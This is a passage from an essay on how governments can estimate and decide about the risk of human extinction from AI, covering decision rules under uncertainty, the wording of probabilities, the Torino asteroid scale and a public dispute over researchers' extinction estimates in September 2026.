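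In *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, Aryeh Englander, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, recommends first working out the cut-offs, the levels of risk at which a decision would change. The next step is to find a rough range for the risk from data, models and experts. If all the plausible estimates lie between two neighbouring cut-offs, no further analysis is needed. For instance, if people would make the same sacrifices at any risk between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate is in that range, a more precise figure would not change what they do. If the estimates fall on both sides of a cut-off, Englander advises asking whether further analysis is worth the effort, splitting the problem into smaller questions, and repeating the process for each. Gary Marcus quotes Englander in his post *p(doom)* and concludes that "imprecision is not an excuse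 for inaction".

Englander admits that choosing the cut-offs is much harder than stating the method. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* proposes that any p(doom) above 1% is enough to show whether an intervention is good or bad. That may be true of cheap research, but not of the long ban in the table. The superforecasters' median is also below 1%.

The government can also use the rule to value further research. Suppose it thinks 0.38% and 3% equally likely to be right. At the average, 1.69%, the delay has an expected benefit of $8.45 trillion and costs $5 trillion, so the government should choose it. If 0.38% is right, however, the delay has an expected net loss of $3.1 trillion. Learning which figure was right would give the government a 50% chance of avoiding that loss, so the knowledge would be worth up to $1.55 trillion. Real research is worth less because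 it seldom settles such a question, and some of it takes too long.

### When the range includes the break-even point

A government that won't average its advisers' figures can keep them all as a set of probabilities. One option then clearly beats another only if it has the lower expected loss under every probability in the set. This test gives the same results as the break-even rule for the research programme and the ban, but it gives no answer for the delay.

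However, someone who acts only when every probability in her range favors acting can miss a certain gain. Suppose she puts the chance of a flood anywhere from 20% to 80%. One ticket pays $100 if there is a flood, another pays $100 if there isn't, and each costs $40. Neither is clearly a good buy, since each is worth between $20 and $80, so she may turn down the first and later the second. But the two together cost $80 and pay $100 whatever happens. She will also tend to leave things as they are. If a government decides this way in a dispute over AI, the side that persuades it that their policy is the default may win.

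A set of probabilities that is too wide also prevents learning. Someone who starts by allowing every probability between 0 and 1 will still allow all of them no matter how much evidence arrives, so a set is useful only if it leaves some figures out from the start.

Maximin, a more decisive rule, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This can be sensible when people know nothing about the odds and could not tolerate a loss, but it ignores probability. If a ban costing $40 trillion removed all the risk of extinction by AI, people following maximin would choose it even if the risk were one in a trillion. If the ban removed only 80% of the risk, extinction would be the worst outcome with or without it, so maximin would rank the two options equally.

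A milder version calculates the expected loss under each probability in the set and chooses the option that does best in the worst case. With a set running from 0.38% to 3%, the government would act as if the risk were 3% and choose the delay. But this lets the most alarmed adviser make the decision. Adding one person who puts the risk at 50% would commit the government to the ban, whatever everyone else thought. Ellsberg's rule reduces this problem by giving some weight to the best estimate. If the best estimate is 0.38% and has three-quarters of the weight, the government acts as if the risk were 1.04%, just enough to justify the delay. Slightly more weight on the best estimate would leave the delay unjustified, and nobody can say what the right weight is.

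In robust decision-making, analysts list many possible futures, test each policy against them, and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them rather than best in any. They then search for conditions in which that policy fails and try to revise the policy to handle them. For the delay, they might find that most of the loss comes from continuing it after AI has turned out to be safe, and propose a shorter delay with a review.

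The procedure works badly when analysts only count futures. One policy might do well in nine futures out of ten and end in extinction in the tenth, while another does well in eight and causes a recession in the other two. The first does well in more futures, but hardly anyone would choose it unless the tenth future was extremely improbable. Counting treats every future as equally likely and every failure as equally bad, and an analyst can change the result by listing the same future twice with small variations. The list may also be incomplete, which is why Carpenter and colleagues think that AI poses a harder problem than Knight's uncertainty.

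In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a policy should do some good even if the risk is negligible. This condition is stricter than robustness requires. It rules out any precaution whose only benefit is preventing the catastrophe, however cheap, just as it would rule out buying a fire extinguisher. The research programme in the table is worth its cost at both medians, but would fail the condition unless it had other uses.

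### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by Bayes' theorem, can object that all this only hides the probability. Savage proved that anyone who obeys his axioms chooses as if she had given each event a single probability and were maximising the expected value of the outcomes to her. A minister who rejects the delay in the table is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if she refuses to name a figure. A reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's site, similarly argues that any choice of which danger to prepare for reflects a view of how likely each one is.

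Knight and Keynes conceded some of this. Knight accepted that someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Keynes thought that the need to act forces people to behave as if they had multiplied every prospect by its probability.

One answer is that a choice reveals only a range of probabilities, as with the president who puts the military on alert for aliens. If the minister pays for the research programme and rejects the delay, she is acting as if the risk were between 0.1% and 1%. Only a long series of consistent choices could narrow the range to one figure, and governments seldom face that many choices about extinction.

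Savage's theorem applies only to people who obey his axioms, and Ellsberg's subjects broke them deliberately. A Bayesian can reply that breaking the axioms costs them money. Suppose a woman values a bet on the known urn at $50 and a bet on the unknown urn at $40. She holds two tickets on the same draw from the unknown urn, one for red and one for black, so she is certain to win $100. She will pay $5 to exchange each for the matching ticket on the known urn. She is then still certain to win $100, but has paid $10 for the exchanges.

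The minister could avoid the loss by considering both exchanges together, but decisions don't always come up together. The example is a good reason to check a set of policies for consistency, but a weaker reason to invent a figure at the start, because consistency alone isn't enough to determine which figure to use. If she has to make a decision first and infer the probability from it, she can't have used that probability to make it.

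Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) adds a practical objection to treating all uncertainty as precise probabilities. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they tend to choose one they have overestimated. Suppose ten precautions would each save 100 lives, and the analysts' estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 50. The highest estimate would average about 177. With a standard deviation of 10, it would average about 115. Ranking precautions by expected value therefore favours the ones people understand least.

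The usual Bayesian remedy is to move each estimate towards what was reasonable to expect beforehand, moving the least reliable estimates furthest. Coverage Critic considers this often unrealistic. It works well where there are records of similar projects, but for an unprecedented catastrophe the starting expectation may be as hard to defend as the estimate it is supposed to correct. The Bayesian is right that people have to judge likelihoods, but those judgements need be no more precise than the decision requires.

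### Rules without a figure

Requiring a minimum number of nines of safety doesn't help when nobody can defend a single figure. The two tournament medians are 2.4 and 1.5 nines, so an official enforcing a minimum of 2.0 would face the same dispute as before.

People can apply a rule about observable conditions without agreeing on a probability. Aviation inspectors can check whether any single failure would bring down an aircraft, even if they disagree about how often that failure happens. For AI, the condition might be a capability threshold or one of the precursors to catastrophe that rival camps have agreed on in advance. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends probabilities for unique events, but it also says that much of the value of forecasting existential risk lies in identifying such precursors, and that the exact spread of p(doom) forecasts matters less.

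Someone still has to judge likelihoods when writing the rule, but a rough judgement may be enough. Suppose a government accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% and would reject the delay, which breaks even at 1%. By Bayes' theorem, any evidence at least 2.7 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not would raise the government's estimate above 1%. The government can ask its advisers now which test results would be evidence of that strength and commit to a delay if one of them occurs. An inspector can later check the result without estimating p(doom). Advisers who start at 3% would already want the delay, but they can support the commitment as better than nothing.

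Such a rule protects people only against dangers its drafters thought to include. If no listed condition occurs, the government learns something about those conditions but can't conclude that AI is safe.

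## Presenting the risk to the people who decide

After advisers have settled on a figure or a range, they still have to explain it to a minister who took no part in the analysis. Their wording can change how large she thinks the risk is, sometimes by more than the advisers' own estimates differed.

### What "serious possibility" means

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts told their government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst (not the physicist Adrian Kent), recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65% in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken it to mean much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had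 in mind, and their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of odds, such as "probable" for 75%, give or take 12 points. They had started with eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. For a danger whose odds nobody could estimate, they wanted analysts to write "possible" with no modifier, which ruled out "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, complained that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers used such words loosely too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the analysts chose their words. Kent conceded the second point and never got his vocabulary adopted.

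American intelligence agencies, NATO and the UN's climate panel (the IPCC) later adopted their own fixed vocabularies. The table applies these and Kent's to four risks.

| Vocabulary | 17% (Ord's total) | 3% (AI experts' median) | 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Kent, 1964 | No term | Almost certainly not | No term | No term |
| US intelligence | Very unlikely | Almost no chance | No term | No term |
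| NATO | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| IPCC | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |

None of the four vocabularies can distinguish 0.38% from one in a million, which are 2.4 and 6.0 nines of safety. Kent's "almost certainly not" covers everything from 2% to 12%, so an official who applied it to Ord's 10% for unaligned AI would tell a minister that AI will almost certainly not ruin humanity's prospects. Even if that wording fits the odds, it would give the minister a very poor idea of the danger. These vocabularies suit questions such as whether one country will invade another, where a 10% chance often needs no action.

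### Whether readers follow the vocabulary

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested the climate panel's terms by showing people sentences from its reports and asking what probability the scientists meant. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that in their largest study, of 10,000 people in 24 countries, only 27% read the terms as the panel intended. The share was 40% when the numbers appeared beside the words. Most of the rest read low probabilities as higher than the panel meant and high ones as lower.

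The first group could have looked the terms up. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), people opened the table of definitions about one time in eight. The panel's ranges also overlap, since "unlikely" means anything below 33%, which includes "very unlikely", below 10%. Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence terms, whose ranges do not overlap. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, used NATO's terms in an invented forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive.

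| Experiment | Participants | Agreement with words alone | With numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, IPCC terms | 10,000 in 24 countries | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, US intelligence terms | 924, just over half in Australia | 32% | 66% |
| Mandel and Irwin, NATO terms | 1,202 in Canada and the United States | 40% | 69% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Wintle and colleagues measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one, while the other two studies counted best guesses that fell inside it. But the results are all in the same direction. Mandel and Irwin also tested a group who saw only the numbers, and they did as well as those who saw both words and numbers, so adding the words did not help.

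Their most worrying result is that, among people who saw only words, the median reading was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". More than a third of this group put the slider within a percentage point of 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw only numbers. Many of the people who chose 50% or close to it probably meant that they had no idea.

These experiments make numbers look a little more effective than they are. The people who saw "60% to 90%" still had it on the screen when the researchers asked what the analyst meant, so they only had to read it back, and nearly a third of them failed to do so. Participants also didn't have to make any decisions, and a minister who can repeat a figure correctly may still not know what to do about it.

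People also take a hint about what to do from the words used to describe a probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read a forecast that called an outcome either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities, on average 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". But 97% of those who read "unlikely" thought of reasons why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Those who read "unlikely" were also about twice as likely to think that the scientist disagreed with other scientists. In an earlier study the paper cites, players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small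 probability".

When Juanchich and colleagues gave the same forecast as a range, 10% to 33%, people reacted much as they did to "a small probability". Neither version made them more concerned about climate change than "unlikely" did. Still, a term that prompts readers to look for reasons not to worry is a poor choice for describing the risk of a catastrophe, and all four vocabularies in the table use such terms at the low end.

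### What a percentage is a percentage of

People can misunderstand numbers too. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast meant. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days with weather conditions like these. New York was the only city where most people chose this answer. People in the European cities thought it the least suitable option. Their first choice was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and their second was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

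All of them understood the number 30, but they disagreed about what it was a share of, because the forecast didn't state it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient leaflets, criticises "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for the same fault. It recommends a sentence such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", which names the group and the period.

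Counting cases also helps people reason. A natural frequency counts cases within a stated group, such as 8 women out of 1,000, and keeps that group as the reference through each step of a calculation. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a review of many experiments in which people had to revise a probability after new evidence. When given probabilities, 4% answered correctly, compared with 24% when given natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, about three in four got it wrong. In their own experiment, Weber and colleagues found that many people given natural frequencies converted them into probabilities before calculating.

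There is only one Earth, so a "3 in 100" risk of extinction needs an explanation of what the hundred are. They could be at least three things. They may be imagined futures, each equally credible on present evidence. They may be the possible states of something people have partly measured, such as the paths an asteroid could be following. Or they may be a forecaster's other predictions, as in "of the events to which this team gave 3%, about 3 in 100 happened". Those events are real, but they show how reliable the team's probabilities are and are not direct evidence about the risk of extinction.

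Imagined cases are still useful for arithmetic. Suppose a minister accepts a 3% chance that a planned AI system would be catastrophically dangerous. The system is then flagged by a test that flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 imagined systems, 30 are dangerous and the test flags 27 of them. The other 970 are safe, and the test flags 97 of them. So 27 of the 124 flagged systems are dangerous, or about 22%. The minister can follow this without knowing Bayes' theorem. But she should remember that the 30 comes from someone's 3% estimate, and that counting whole systems does nothing to support that estimate.

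The way a probability is written also affects how large the risk seems. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) reports an experiment in which people saw the same risk as a percentage, a number in 100, a number in 1,000 and "1 in *x*". Compared with the percentage, the other three formats raised perceived risk by 11, 13 and 30 points respectively. The effect of "1 in *x*" may be weaker for risks as small as one in a thousand, the smallest tested.

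The opposite can happen when people produce a figure instead of reading one. In the survey by the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament, members of the public gave far lower estimates of the probability of extinction when they answered in odds. A person who has to fill in the blank in "1 in …" can easily write a million, while "1 in 30" makes a reader think of the one case. An adviser who compares two risks should therefore write both the same way, because a difference in format may change which one looks worse.

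### Micromorts, coins and nines

The micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of dying, was meant to sound less frightening than a bare probability. According to Gizmodo, a person runs a risk of one micromort by driving 250 miles, walking 17 miles or drinking Miami's tap water for a year. The article's writer did not find this reassuring. This is one person's reaction, not experimental evidence, but it suggests that comparing a new danger with a familiar one can make the familiar one seem worse instead of making the new one seem small.

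For extinction, the comparison misleads in another way, because a unit of individual risk doesn't show whether people would die separately or all together. Ord's figure for an asteroid or comet is one in a million over a century, which is one micromort per person, the same as a 250-mile drive. If eight billion people each took that drive, about 8,000 would die in separate accidents and everyone else would survive. The asteroid or comet risk also gives 8,000 expected deaths, but as a tiny chance of losing everyone, along with all later generations.

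Gizmodo prefers to compare the risk to throwing 20 coins and getting 20 heads, which has a chance of almost exactly one in a million. The number of coins is a logarithmic scale, because each extra coin halves the chance that all land heads. One nine of safety equals about 3.3 coins. The AI experts' 3% is then about as likely as five heads in a row, and the superforecasters' 0.38% about as likely as eight. These odds are easier to grasp than 1.5 and 2.4 nines, because anyone can get a feel for them by tossing a handful of coins.

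Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary readers can cope with nines. Numbers worked well in the studies by Wintle and colleagues and by Mandel and Irwin, but none of those studies included a logarithmic unit, so the results support percentages and may not apply to nines. A fair trial would give one group of readers percentages, another "1 in *x*" and a third nines, and ask everyone which of two risks is larger and by how much. It should also ask them to choose between cutting the risk of a one-off disaster from 20% to 10% and cutting the risk of an equally deadly one from 1% to 0.1%. If readers given nines tend to pick the second, which saves far fewer lives, the unit would do harm even when people understand it perfectly.

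### The Torino scale

Astronomers already use a standard scale to tell the public about one-off catastrophes. Richard Binzel of MIT devised the Torino scale, and the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. It rates a possible asteroid impact from 0 to 10 by combining how likely it is with how much damage it would do. NASA notes that the scale does not account for how much time remains before the possible impact. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a locality, and level 4 means the same chance of one that could devastate a region. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen.

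Each level also comes with advice. In *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005), Binzel says that warnings about very unlikely impacts had frightened people, which was the opposite of what he wanted. Donald Yeomans of NASA complained that the public saw the agency predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day. So astronomers reworded the advice without changing the calculations. Level 2 had "merited concern", but now it merits attention by astronomers, with "no cause for public attention or public concern".

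Brian Marsden of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics thought this missed the scale's real fault, that it did not show how poorly astronomers knew an object's orbit. He proposed dividing the time they had tracked an object by the time left until the possible impact, and ignoring any object with a ratio below 0.01.

The revised scale had its hardest test twenty years later. At the end of December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The table gives NASA's figures, with Tao's units for comparison.

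| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Nines of safety | Torino level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1% | 2.0 | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 1.8 | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 2.6 | Below 3 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 4.4 | 0 |

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first object to reach level 3 on the Torino scale. *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that its impact probability of 3.1% was the highest NASA had recorded for an object of its size or larger. Scientific American gave the probability as both 3.1% and one in 32, and called the asteroid a "city killer".

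The asteroid was following only one path, but the observations were compatible with a range of orbits. Georgia Tech's *How Do Scientists Calculate the Probability That an Asteroid Could Hit Earth?* (2025), by the asteroid researcher Toshi Hirabayashi, explains that the percentage is the share of those orbits that would end in a collision. This is a natural frequency, and it makes sense with only one Earth because the cases it counts are possible orbits.

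It also explains the sudden fall. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 Earths long, all equally likely, with the Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If the next observation leaves the Earth off the line, the chance drops to zero.

While the figure was climbing, ESA (2025), the European Space Agency, told the public that the rise was "an expected result". A rise was to be expected only if the Earth stayed on the line. In the example, the Earth had a 32% chance of still being on the line after the first shortening and a 68% chance of being off it, so on average the figure should have stayed at 1%. If astronomers had expected the figure to rise, they should have raised it at once. Readers who watched it go from 1% to 2.3% to 3.1% may well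 have thought they were seeing a trend, and ESA's phrase did little to correct that impression.

The Torino scale served decision-makers better in the case of asteroid 2024 YR4. The asteroid stayed at level 3 for more than three weeks, and the official description of that level states that new observations will most likely lower the rating to 0. Even when the chance of impact was 3.1%, there was a 97% chance of a miss. The scale also accounts for size, which matters when comparing 2024 YR4 with Apophis, an asteroid about 300 metres wide that briefly had a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2004. Percentages and nines both rank Apophis as the less dangerous of the two, but the Torino scale ranked it higher, at level 4, and anyone who cares about expected loss would agree with that ranking.

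Using Marsden's ratio would not have prevented the public alarm. The ratio was about 0.01 when the asteroid reached level 3, after a month of tracking and nearly eight years before the possible impact, and about 0.02 at the peak. Hirabayashi felt that the percentage alone gave people little guidance, and suggested that astronomers might wait for more data or find new measures.

The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon on the same day rose from 0.8% in February 2025 to 4.3%. The asteroid then became too faint for every telescope except the James Webb, which observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. In March, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact and said that the asteroid would pass the Moon at 21,200 kilometres. The agency stressed that the orbit had not changed and was only known more precisely. As of December 2026, the asteroid does not threaten Earth or the Moon.

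An equivalent scale for AI would be easy to draw up but hard to use. Torino ratings depend on a probability that two agencies can calculate separately and get nearly the same answer (ESA's peak was 2.8%). Astronomers can also promise that a level 3 will probably become a 0, because telescopes settle the matter within weeks, but nobody can make a similar promise about extinction by AI.

### September 2026

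On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". The post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under human control.

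Numbers like this had circulated among researchers for years. Axios reports that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, while people outside compared it with the risk they would accept from an aircraft or a drug. They imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off. Others took the number as a blunder, or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares, though Coxon had denied in advance that it was marketing.

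The public was already worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Given how people read such words, they almost certainly did not mean "likely" in NATO's sense, which would put the risk at 60% or higher, several times Hubinger's 10%. But the survey does suggest that the shock came less from the size of Hubinger's number than from hearing it from someone who worked on the problem.

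Jake Gold, a software engineer who accepts that AI poses serious risks, objected to presenting them as probabilities in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026). He argued that when an alignment science lead says "10%", journalists and the public hear an expert estimate backed by data, when it is a personal credence about an event nobody has seen. Epidemiologists during the COVID-19 pandemic had earlier outbreaks to study, but AI researchers have nothing comparable. He advised explaining how things could go wrong and leaving out the figure. He also recommended a post by the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thought it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear.

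Sherman Kent's rule partly supports Gold, since Kent wanted analysts with no basis for odds to write "possible" and stop. In practice, though, people write more than "possible". Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave no percentage, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Like "serious possibility", that phrase will mean 2% to one reader and 50% to another, and nobody could ever show that Christiano was wrong.

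People worried about AI had argued over this among themselves long before. In the discussion of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)*, the poster held that explicit probabilities strike most people as strange, and that attaching them to a strange claim makes both easier to reject. Campaigners had warned the world about nuclear war and climate change without them. One commenter added that a bare figure sounds like a constant of nature, though the risk depends on what people do. Another replied that numbers had helped, because many people who had dismissed the subject, thinking it relied on minuscule probabilities, listened once they heard that the probabilities were not minuscule. A third repeated a remark that if people don't argue about percentages, they argue about yes or no instead.

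Gold is right that Hubinger's post gave no evidence for its figure, which needed some. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median chance of 1.1% that AI would all but wipe out humanity by 2050. Hubinger's estimate was about nine times higher, for a much shorter period. He may have had good reasons, since AI has advanced faster than those experts expected, but a reader of the post could not have known that there was a gap to explain. Leaving out the number would also have hidden the gap. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, sets a better example. He puts the risk at 10% to 20%, and also told CNN, in a remark quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

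### A model statement

A minister's briefing on extinction by AI could put the risk like this:

AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave a median of 0.4%. These figures are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases, and they already allow for the precautions that respondents expected people to take. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

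The first sentence gives the event, the period, the figure and the people who estimated it, because a headline writer or a hurried official may use nothing else. The range and the basis follow. The statement omits "unlikely" because the word would invite the minister to think of reasons why the event won't happen, and "3 in 100" because she would wonder what the hundred refers to. An engineer on her staff might like to see "1.5 nines" in brackets after the 3%, and including it would do no harm.

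The range is the most directly useful part for the decision-maker, because she can check whether it lies entirely above or entirely below a precaution's break-even risk.
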